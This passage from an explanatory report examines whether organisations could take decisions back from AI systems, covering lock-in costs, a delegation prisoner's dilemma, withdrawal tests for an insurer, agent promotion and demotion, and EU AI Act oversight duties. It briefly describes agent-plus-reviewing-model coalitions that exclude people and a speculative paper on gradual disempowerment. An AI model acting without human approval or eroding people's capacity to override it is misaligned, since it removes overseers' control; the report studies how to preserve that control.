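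The reversals broke the conditions in different ways. In England, public anger made the model's grades much harder to defend within days. In the example, raising the system's risk from 15 to 22 would bring its total to 64, again higher than the person's. Klarna found that quality was lower than it wanted. The Commonwealth Bank had misjudged how much work remained for people, so the system may never have had the lower total for those 45 jobs. The inequality assumes that an organisation knows its costs, and the bank's apology suggests that it did not. AccComp dropped its software to simplify its IT, a benefit that the comparison for a single task does not include.

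These cases show that the conditions often fail, but returning decisions to people is still not easy. AccComp's experience suggests that the assumption about people's costs can be wrong in the other direction, because people who are out of practice work more slowly and make more mistakes. Suppose that practised staff would cost 60 a month, including risk, but staff who have relied on the system would cost 80 for the first 24 months. If the system's total cost rises to 64 a month, an organisation starting afresh would choose people. One that already uses the system would lose 16 a month for two years by switching, or 384 in total, and then save 4 a month, so it would need another eight years to break even.

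More generally, let $K$ be the total extra cost of relearning and switching, and $T$ the number of months the organisation looks ahead. With $A$ as the system's monthly total and $H$ as that of practised staff, a return pays only if

$$(A-H)\,T>K.$$

In the example, $A-H$ is 4 and $K$ is 480, so a company that plans five years ahead would keep the system, even though it would not choose the system today if its staff were in practice. The company is locked in even though no system is refusing to give up control. Lock-in can also occur when the system has become worse than people, a case the irreversibility result does not cover.

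Banerjee and Singh extend their model so that people can improve through training and the AI system can improve through investment. The gain from a little more training is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the person gets the task, so it is greatest when the person and the system are evenly matched. If the person's chance falls from 50% to 5%, the gain drops by about four fifths. Training for people would therefore tend to stop once the system is well ahead, which is when an organisation that might need to take the work back would have most reason to continue it.

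A rule could require that people do some share of the work. In the model, if the system is cheaper than every person, the organisation leaves people only the minimum share the rule requires. People would keep some practice, but only on the tasks the rule covers, and an organisation would have an incentive to leave them the easiest ones.

### When checking becomes a disadvantage

Competition between users can also make it hard to return to careful human judgement. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, distinguishes five ways of using an AI system, from the most reflective to the least:

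- *Reflective augmentation:* the user argues with the output and accepts a conclusion only after working through the reasons.
- *Collaborative synthesis:* the user and the system revise the work in turns.
- *Supervisory verification:* the system produces a draft, and the user audits it before using it.
- *Selective offloading:* the user examines important work closely and hands over the rest.
- *Instrumental delegation:* the user accepts the output unless an error is obvious.

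People move between these depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. AccComp's accountants trusted the software, saw no errors and found the task laborious, so they had little reason to go back to checking.

Hila then considers what happens when many people choose at once. Suppose two consultants compete for clients, with invented payoffs. If both check their AI system's work, each gets 3. If only one checks, the one who delegates everything works faster and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both delegate, errors spread, clients lose confidence in both, and each gets 1. Delegating gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both delegate and get 1 instead of 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

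Hila calls the outcome *delegation lock-in*: even people who would rather check give up because they cannot keep pace with those who don't. He describes the benefit of delegating when $n$ people do it as

$$U(n)=\frac{P(n)}{C}+rn,$$

where $P$ is the quality of the result, $C$ the effort it takes, and $r$ the advantage of working the same way as each additional user. Suppose $C$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.1, and quality falls from 10 to 6 as the number of users rises from 20 to 80. The benefit still rises from 12 to 14, so people keep delegating although the results have become much worse. If $r$ is only 0.05, it falls from 11 to 10. Whether users are locked in therefore depends on how much they gain from doing what others do, and Hila offers no data on this.

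Hila proposes that institutions change the payoffs through audits, penalties, or rules on disclosing AI use and recording where information came from. In the consultants' case, a penalty of 3 for unchecked work would be enough to make checking the better choice whatever the rival does. Checking would bring 3 rather than 2 against a careful rival, and 0 rather than −2 against one who delegates. This assumes that someone reliably detects unchecked work, which may be difficult if it usually looks fine. Hila also allows for a mixed outcome, in which a lasting minority of careful users keeps everyone else from delegating completely.

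The model describes populations of individual users, so it applies to organisations only by analogy. AccComp's accountants stopped checking even though they were colleagues rather than rivals. But the way they regained their skills resembles Hila's remedy. They had ignored optional training for years, and their skills recovered after clients and the tax office found errors and management made training compulsory. A union at the Commonwealth Bank and protesters in England also applied pressure from outside the group that had chosen to automate.

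### Cases that nobody reports

These examples probably make returning decisions look easier than it is. A company has little reason to announce that it tried to replace a system and failed, and even less that it wanted to but was afraid to try. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found AccComp's problem by accident, during interviews about automation in general, and they expect most managers would be wary of revealing anything similar. The Data Justice Lab looked for systems that public bodies had stopped using, so its survey cannot show how many equally troubled systems stayed in use.

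Public cases could greatly overstate how often organisations succeed in returning decisions to people. Suppose 100 organisations want to return a decision to people. Forty never try, 30 try and fail, and 30 succeed. If half the successes become public but only a tenth of the failures, an observer will hear of 15 successes and three failures. The success rate will appear to be 83%, but the actual rate is 50% among organisations that tried and 30% among all those that wanted to.

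Forced withdrawals would give less biased evidence, because they also affect organisations that would never have chosen to give up their system. Italy's ban on ChatGPT was one, but it was brief and easy to get round. When a supplier retires a model or loses the right to sell it, all the customers using that model face the same deadline. A researcher could follow these customers and count how many gave the work back to people, how many bought a replacement, and how many could no longer do the work properly.

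## How can an organisation test whether it could take decisions back?

Before a supplier fails, an organisation can test whether its staff could manage alone by switching a system off for a limited time in part of its work and measuring what happens. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their *reversibility capacity*, the ability to restore human decision-making to an acceptable standard in an acceptable time. They add that organisations would have to maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation that this requires.

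### Audits and minimum numbers of people

In June 2026 Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues were developing *agency audits*. Governments, companies and researchers could use them to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as they already assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack. RAND had apparently not published or run one by early October 2026.

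To find out whether an organisation could take decisions back, auditors would have to test the organisation as well as the model. If two insurers lost the same model, one might be helpless and the other barely affected, depending on how many experienced staff each had kept.

The closest published work, *AuthorityLens* (2026), examines software rather than organisations. It covers 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, which are AI agents that write and run code. The researchers used each program's source code to establish what the agent, the user and any reviewing model could do, then ran controlled tests to find out whose contribution each outcome required. They used the results to derive the minimal coalitions, which are groups that can produce an outcome together but not if any member is left out. For example, if an agent can delete a file only after the user approves, the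 minimal coalition for deleting files is the agent and the user. If a reviewing model can approve instead, the agent and that model also form a minimal coalition, which includes no people. The tests supplied the user's approval as an input, so they can't show whether real users read what they approve.

Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider setting a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

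Such a rule should apply to the minimal coalition with the fewest people, because an average across coalitions can hide that case. Suppose a board of five people and four independent systems decides by majority. People make up 56% of a minimal coalition on average, yet the four systems need only one person's vote to pass a proposal. If a proposal needs $q$ votes and $s$ systems have seats, the coalition with the fewest people contains $q-s$ of them, as long as $s$ is no larger than $q$. A nine-member board that decides by majority and wants every proposal to need at least two people's votes could therefore have no more than three systems.

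Even a large number of human approvers may not be enough to keep a decision under human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes Starbucks Korea's May 2026 promotion of a tumbler it called a "tank", which launched on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people thought the slogan, allegedly written by an AI tool, mocked the country's democracy movement, and the company's chief executive lost his job. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

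A stricter rule could count only people whose approval is more than a formality. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), this means they can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else.

### What pilots, hospitals and banks practise

Airline pilots have to be ready to take over from automation at short notice. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals manually, at least periodically. It also suggests practising with different combinations of automatic functions switched off. Airlines are not legally required to follow this guidance. In an earlier draft, reported in AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, the FAA warned that pilots might not be proficient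 enough when a situation requires immediate manual control.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Werfelman (2015) explains in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots had lost proficiency in some cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, while other skills remained relatively intact. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills tend to last, like riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation.

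*Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to a runway, is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. But the pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Neither study tested the FAA's recommendations directly, but together they suggest that an organisation should have people practise the whole decision, including the thinking, not just the final step of entering it.

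In the United States, the federal government's SAFER guides recommend that hospitals prepare for failures of their electronic records by keeping paper forms ready, training staff to use them, and holding unannounced drills at least once a year. Some evidence suggests that written procedures don't guarantee a smooth response. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) examined 76 reports of safety problems during such failures. Staff had carried out the downtime procedures successfully in only 21 of them. In 35, staff had not followed the procedures or the hospital had none. Hospitals are less likely to file a report when everything goes well, so these figures probably understate how often the procedures work.

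A drill of this kind mainly tests whether doctors can get and pass on information, because they normally decide on treatment themselves, with or without the computer. A hospital that uses AI to find growths or read scans would have to switch off the AI too, and check what its doctors missed.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the European Union (2022) adopted for the financial sector, requires banks and insurers to plan for the loss of important suppliers. They must be able to end a contract for important computer services without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming the service to clients. They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house.

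According to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, the aim is for financial firms to withstand, respond to and recover from disruption to their technology. A backup machine can achieve that. If a bank's credit-scoring supplier fails and the bank switches to a rival's model within an hour, its exit plan has worked, even though no loan officer has judged an application. Similarly, a hospital could pass a continuity test by switching to a second copy of its records system. Of these practices, only manual flying requires people to do the automated task themselves.

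### Designing a withdrawal test

Suppose an insurer has 40 claims staff in eight teams of five, and an AI system that now decides most claims. Before testing whether staff could take those decisions back, the insurer needs a list of what the system does. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, proposes a register of every task a team has delegated, with the reasons, the degree of autonomy and the past results. With a register, the accounting firm AccComp might have known that its software was allocating depreciation differences. The insurer can then choose to test the decisions where mistakes would do the most harm and where planted errors show that people have little real authority. If the system also filters what staff see, the insurer has to give them the unfiltered cases for the test.

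The insurer then needs a human baseline, ideally from before it introduced the system, showing how many claims people decided correctly, how many they handled a week and how often two people reached the same decision on the same file. If nobody kept such records, the insurer can give staff old claims for which specialists have agreed the right answer. It should set its standard before the test. For example, within eight weeks of losing the system, staff must get 90% of claims right and leave none waiting more than 15 days.

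Keeping a fixed set of reference claims also lets the insurer compare results from one year to the next. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of randomised trials with people and AI. The solutions they document include standard libraries of tasks and records of which version of the testing tools researchers used. The insurer should also record which version of the AI system each team used before the test, because a new version could change how much people relied on it.

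Next, the insurer withdraws the system from two randomly chosen teams for eight weeks, then gives it back and withdraws it from another two, until all eight have worked without it. Random selection prevents managers from sending their best team first. The six teams that still have the system show which changes would have happened anyway, such as a rise in claims after a storm. The Polish colonoscopy study lacked this comparison. The insurer also has to assign claims to teams at random and make sure that staff don't replace the system with a public chatbot, as Italian programmers may have done during the ban on ChatGPT.

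Eight weeks should be long enough to distinguish a temporary drop from a lasting loss of skill, at least roughly. The small number of teams is harder to overcome. Claims from the same team resemble each other because the same people decide them, which reduces how much each extra claim tells the insurer. If $m$ is the number of claims the insurer checks in a team and $\rho$ the correlation between their results, these claims carry as much information as

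$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.02, checking 200 claims is worth about 40 independent ones, and checking 400 is worth about 45. The insurer would learn much more by adding teams than by checking more claims in each.

During the test, the insurer measures four things:

- *Quality:* specialists decide a random sample of the claims again, without knowing which teams had the system.
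- *Backlog:* the number of claims past their deadline, and the age of the oldest.
- *Time to recover:* the number of weeks before a team meets the standards for quality and waiting time, and then continues to meet them for at least two weeks.
- *Reasons:* whether the person named on a decision can explain it.

For the last of these, the insurer could ask the person which fact would have changed the outcome. A claims handler might answer that she would have paid for the water damage if the pipe had burst suddenly instead of leaking for months. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, treats this kind of contrastive explanation as the minimum somebody needs to challenge a decision. The paper also raises the problem that such an explanation may have played no part in the decision. To check, the insurer could give another handler from the same team a copy of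 the file, changed to say that the pipe burst suddenly. If that handler rejects the claim too, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

### Deciding without seeing the system's answer

A safer variant is to leave the system running and give staff some claims without its output. They record what they would decide, but the system's decision stands. If each of the 40 handlers did this for five claims a week, at 45 minutes a claim, it would take about a tenth of their time and give them regular practice.

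This resembles a known way to make people less dependent on advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that people relied on an AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. They also liked that design less than ones that showed the recommendation straight away. An insurer could therefore expect some complaints, especially if staff see the exercise as extra work with no effect on customers.

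To find out whether the handlers or the system does better, specialists need to examine only the claims on which the two disagree, because on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. Suppose the handlers judge 200 claims a week, each of which the insurer should either pay or reject. If the system is right on 90% and the handlers on 85%, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 156 claims and disagree on 44. Specialists would find the system right on 27 of the 44 and the handlers right on 17. The insurer should also check a few of the agreed claims, since both would be wrong on about three.

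The insurer has to correct the 17 mistaken decisions, not just record them as data, because it now knows that it treated those customers wrongly.

Blind decisions can show whether people still have the skill, but not whether the organisation could return the work to them. Handlers who know their answer will have no effect may take less care, or more than they could under pressure, and five claims a week are too few to create a backlog. The rest of the organisation also carries on as usual, so the exercise wouldn't reveal that the payments department depends on a code that only the system produces. It also wouldn't show whether handlers would be willing to reject a large claim under their own name. The insurer could learn about this by letting the handler's decision stand in a small random share of cases.

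### Ten thousand claims a week

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims a week. Its 40 handlers can each decide 50, so together they can decide 2,000. If the system disappears, 8,000 claims a week go undecided, and after four weeks 32,000 customers are waiting, even if every handler is as skilled as before the system arrived. If the handlers get 90% of their decisions right, a test of skill alone would give the insurer a score of 90%, but it would decide only 1,800 claims a week correctly and on time, or 18% of those it receives.

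Testing two teams at a time could miss this problem. A team normally receives 1,250 claims a week, and its five members can decide 250 of them without the system. If managers send the other 1,000 to teams that still have the system, the tested team will appear to cope, but no team could take those claims if all eight lost the system at once. The insurer therefore has to record how many claims each tested team passes on and calculate what would happen in a complete withdrawal.

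The insurer could reduce the load through triage, which means sorting claims by how much attention they need. Suppose 7,000 of the weekly claims are small, averaging 100 euros, and the other 3,000 average 2,000 euros. During an emergency, the insurer could pay all the small claims automatically and have people judge the larger ones, which make up 30% of the claims but about 90% of the money claimed. If 5% of the small claims are invalid, paying those would cost 35,000 euros a week, whereas having people judge all the small claims would take 140 more handlers. The cost would probably rise if customers discovered that nobody was checking small claims.

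Under this rule, as with the automatic payment of small invoices, people set the limit but don't decide the individual cases below it. If the insurer uses an AI model to choose which claims are important enough for a person to decide, that model has agenda control.

Triage still leaves 1,000 large claims undecided every week, so the insurer also needs reserve staff, such as former handlers who have moved to other departments.

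| Arrangement | Claims for people to judge each week | Claims people can decide | Weekly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 handlers, no triage | 10,000 | 2,000 | +8,000 |
| 40 handlers with triage | 3,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
| Triage and 20 reserves | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Triage and 30 reserves | 3,000 | 3,500 | −500 |

If the reserves take four weeks to arrive, the backlog will have reached 4,000 claims. Twenty reserves can stop it growing but can't reduce it. Thirty can clear it in another eight weeks, so the whole recovery takes 12 weeks. This assumes that the reserves have kept up their skills. If they have forgotten so much that each can decide only 30 claims a week, the backlog will still grow by 100 claims a week with thirty reserves.

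Keeping thirty former handlers in practice for one day a month would take the working time of about one and a half extra employees. That is far cheaper than permanently employing the 160 additional handlers needed to judge every claim without the system.

### Harm, preparation and easy passes

The strongest reason against a real withdrawal is that customers may get worse decisions. In the eight-team test, people would decide about 16,000 claims. If they are right on 90% and the system would have been right on 95%, the test causes 800 extra wrong decisions, as well as delays. If an unprepared withdrawal would cause 10,000 extra wrong decisions, and lessons from the test would halve this number, the test prevents more errors than it causes only if the chance of such a withdrawal is above 16%. Testing just two teams would cause 200 extra wrong decisions and lower this threshold to 4% if the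 insurer learned as much, which it probably wouldn't.

An organisation can limit the harm from a test by beginning with blind decisions, testing decisions it can easily correct, having specialists check the most serious cases before customers hear the result, and stopping if errors pass a limit set in advance. Where a mistake could kill somebody, it can use simulated cases, as airlines do. But if people turn out to decide better than the system, withdrawing it helps customers, and learning this is more important than learning how long recovery takes.

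Staff who know the date of a drill will prepare for it, perhaps by rereading the manual, clearing their desks and arranging for the best people to be on duty. This gives them useful practice, but it makes the organisation look readier than it usually is. A manager could instead tell staff that each team will lose the system at some point in the year, without saying when, and choose the date and the people at random. The test should include people who joined after the system arrived, since they may never have learned to work without it.

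An organisation can also set its standard so low that it always passes, and it has a strong incentive to do so if a regulator or the board is watching. Using the old human baseline makes this harder, and so does asking somebody outside the department to choose the reference cases. Publishing the figures would also help, because "90% right after eleven weeks, with 4,000 claims waiting" is harder to misread than "passed".

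Passing a test could also make managers comfortable about automating more. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, calls a related problem *legitimacy laundering*. An institution creates a formal way to object to its AI systems, gains a reputation for listening, and uses that reputation to delegate even more. The paper offers this as a concept and discusses channels for objections rather than withdrawal tests, but a test that everyone passes could serve the same purpose. An organisation could guard against this by treating a pass as valid only for the arrangement it tested, and testing again if it extends the system to new decisions or cuts staff.

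The same paper proposes a *reversibility threshold*, the point beyond which an institution can no longer rebuild its human capacity through normal processes because doing so would cost too much compared with keeping the AI. It does not specify where that point lies, but an organisation could at least repeat its tests to see whether it is moving towards its own limit. Suppose recovery takes four weeks in one year, six in the next and nine in the third, and the insurer can survive a recovery of up to 12 weeks. It has passed all three tests, but if recovery times keep growing by half each year, it will fail the next one.

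### Promoting and demoting a system

Withdrawing a system completely is the most drastic way to take decisions back. In mid-2026 Chin and colleagues proposed that organisations should expand an AI system's responsibilities in small steps that can be reversed one at a time. They borrow from the Peter Principle, the joke that companies promote good employees until they reach a job they can't do. An AI system, too, will eventually be given work that it does worse than the people or software it replaced. The organisation should then return it to the last level at which it was useful. Chin and colleagues write that AI systems should be open to promotion, demotion or even being "fired", and that the organisation needs a fallback plan for each case. They cite Klarna's customer service as an example of going too far at once.

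An organisation can demote a system only if somebody can still do the job the system is losing. If the insurer lets its specialists go as soon as the system takes over large claims, it can no longer reverse that step, however carefully it planned the sequence. It would have to keep enough specialists until the system has proved reliable, and test their skills before each further promotion of the system.

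Weber and Taneja (2026), who work for a company that builds such software, describe a more detailed scheme in *The Digital Apprentice*. An AI agent only observes at first. It then drafts work for a supervisor to review in full, later produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The agent can be at a different stage for each skill, so it might settle windscreen claims alone but only draft decisions on house fire claims.

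Promotion depends on how often people have to correct the agent. Let $\rho_t$ be the share of its outputs that needed correction in the latest batch. After the observation stage, the agent can move up only if

$$\rho_t<\rho_{t-3}\quad\text{and}\quad \rho_t\le\tau,$$

where $\rho_{t-3}$ is the share three batches earlier and $\tau$ a fixed limit. If there is a reliable automatic measure of quality, the agent has to pass that as well. A person must also authorise the promotion. Demotion needs no authorisation, and happens automatically when corrections become too frequent or the agent meets cases too unlike those it has seen before.

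With a limit of 5%, an agent whose correction rates over four batches were 12%, 9%, 6% and 4% would qualify, but one that needed corrections in 1% of cases throughout would not, because it hadn't improved. The rule would need an exception for agents whose correction rates are low from the start.

A more serious weakness, which Weber and Taneja recognise and override rates share, is that corrections also become rarer when reviewers stop checking. They recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and occasionally planting errors. Their small pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had another AI model score the results. It tested whether the software could detect and repair falling quality, not whether people could take work back after a demotion.

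The claims example shows why the size of each step matters. If the system loses the right to act alone but still drafts decisions, and a handler needs five minutes to check a draft, checking 10,000 claims a week takes 833 hours. The 40 handlers have 1,500 hours, assuming a week of 37.5 hours, so they can manage, though five minutes may be too short for a real check. If the insurer withdraws the system completely, the same claims take 7,500 hours. An insurer with enough staff for the first change may have far too few for the second.

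Managers also have to be willing to reduce a system's authority. *HAIF* argues that organisations under pressure to be productive tend to delegate more and more, so teams should be able to return a task to people "without friction or stigma". A manager who has to admit a failed project to do this will probably wait longer than one who does it routinely every few months.

### What European law requires

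The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). An agency that uses AI to decide benefit claims would have these duties, but an insurer that uses it to settle claims for burst pipes probably wouldn't, because that use isn't listed.

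Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

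The Act sets something close to a participation threshold for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties expressly requires an organisation to show that people could do the work if it withdrew the system. The Act mentions backup plans as a way to make systems robust, but the backup can be another machine. A benefits agency could therefore have a working stop button, trained overseers and a written procedure, and still leave 8,000 claims a week undecided after someone pressed the button.

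A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if nobody can use it without causing serious harm. An overseer who knows that stopping the system would leave thousands of families without money has formal authority to stop it but little real authority. The CJEU looked past formal authority in a similar way when it treated SCHUFA's score as a decision. But that case concerned a different law, and the AI Act's wording covers oversight while a system is in use, so it is uncertain whether a court would apply the Act's requirement to what happens after the system is stopped.
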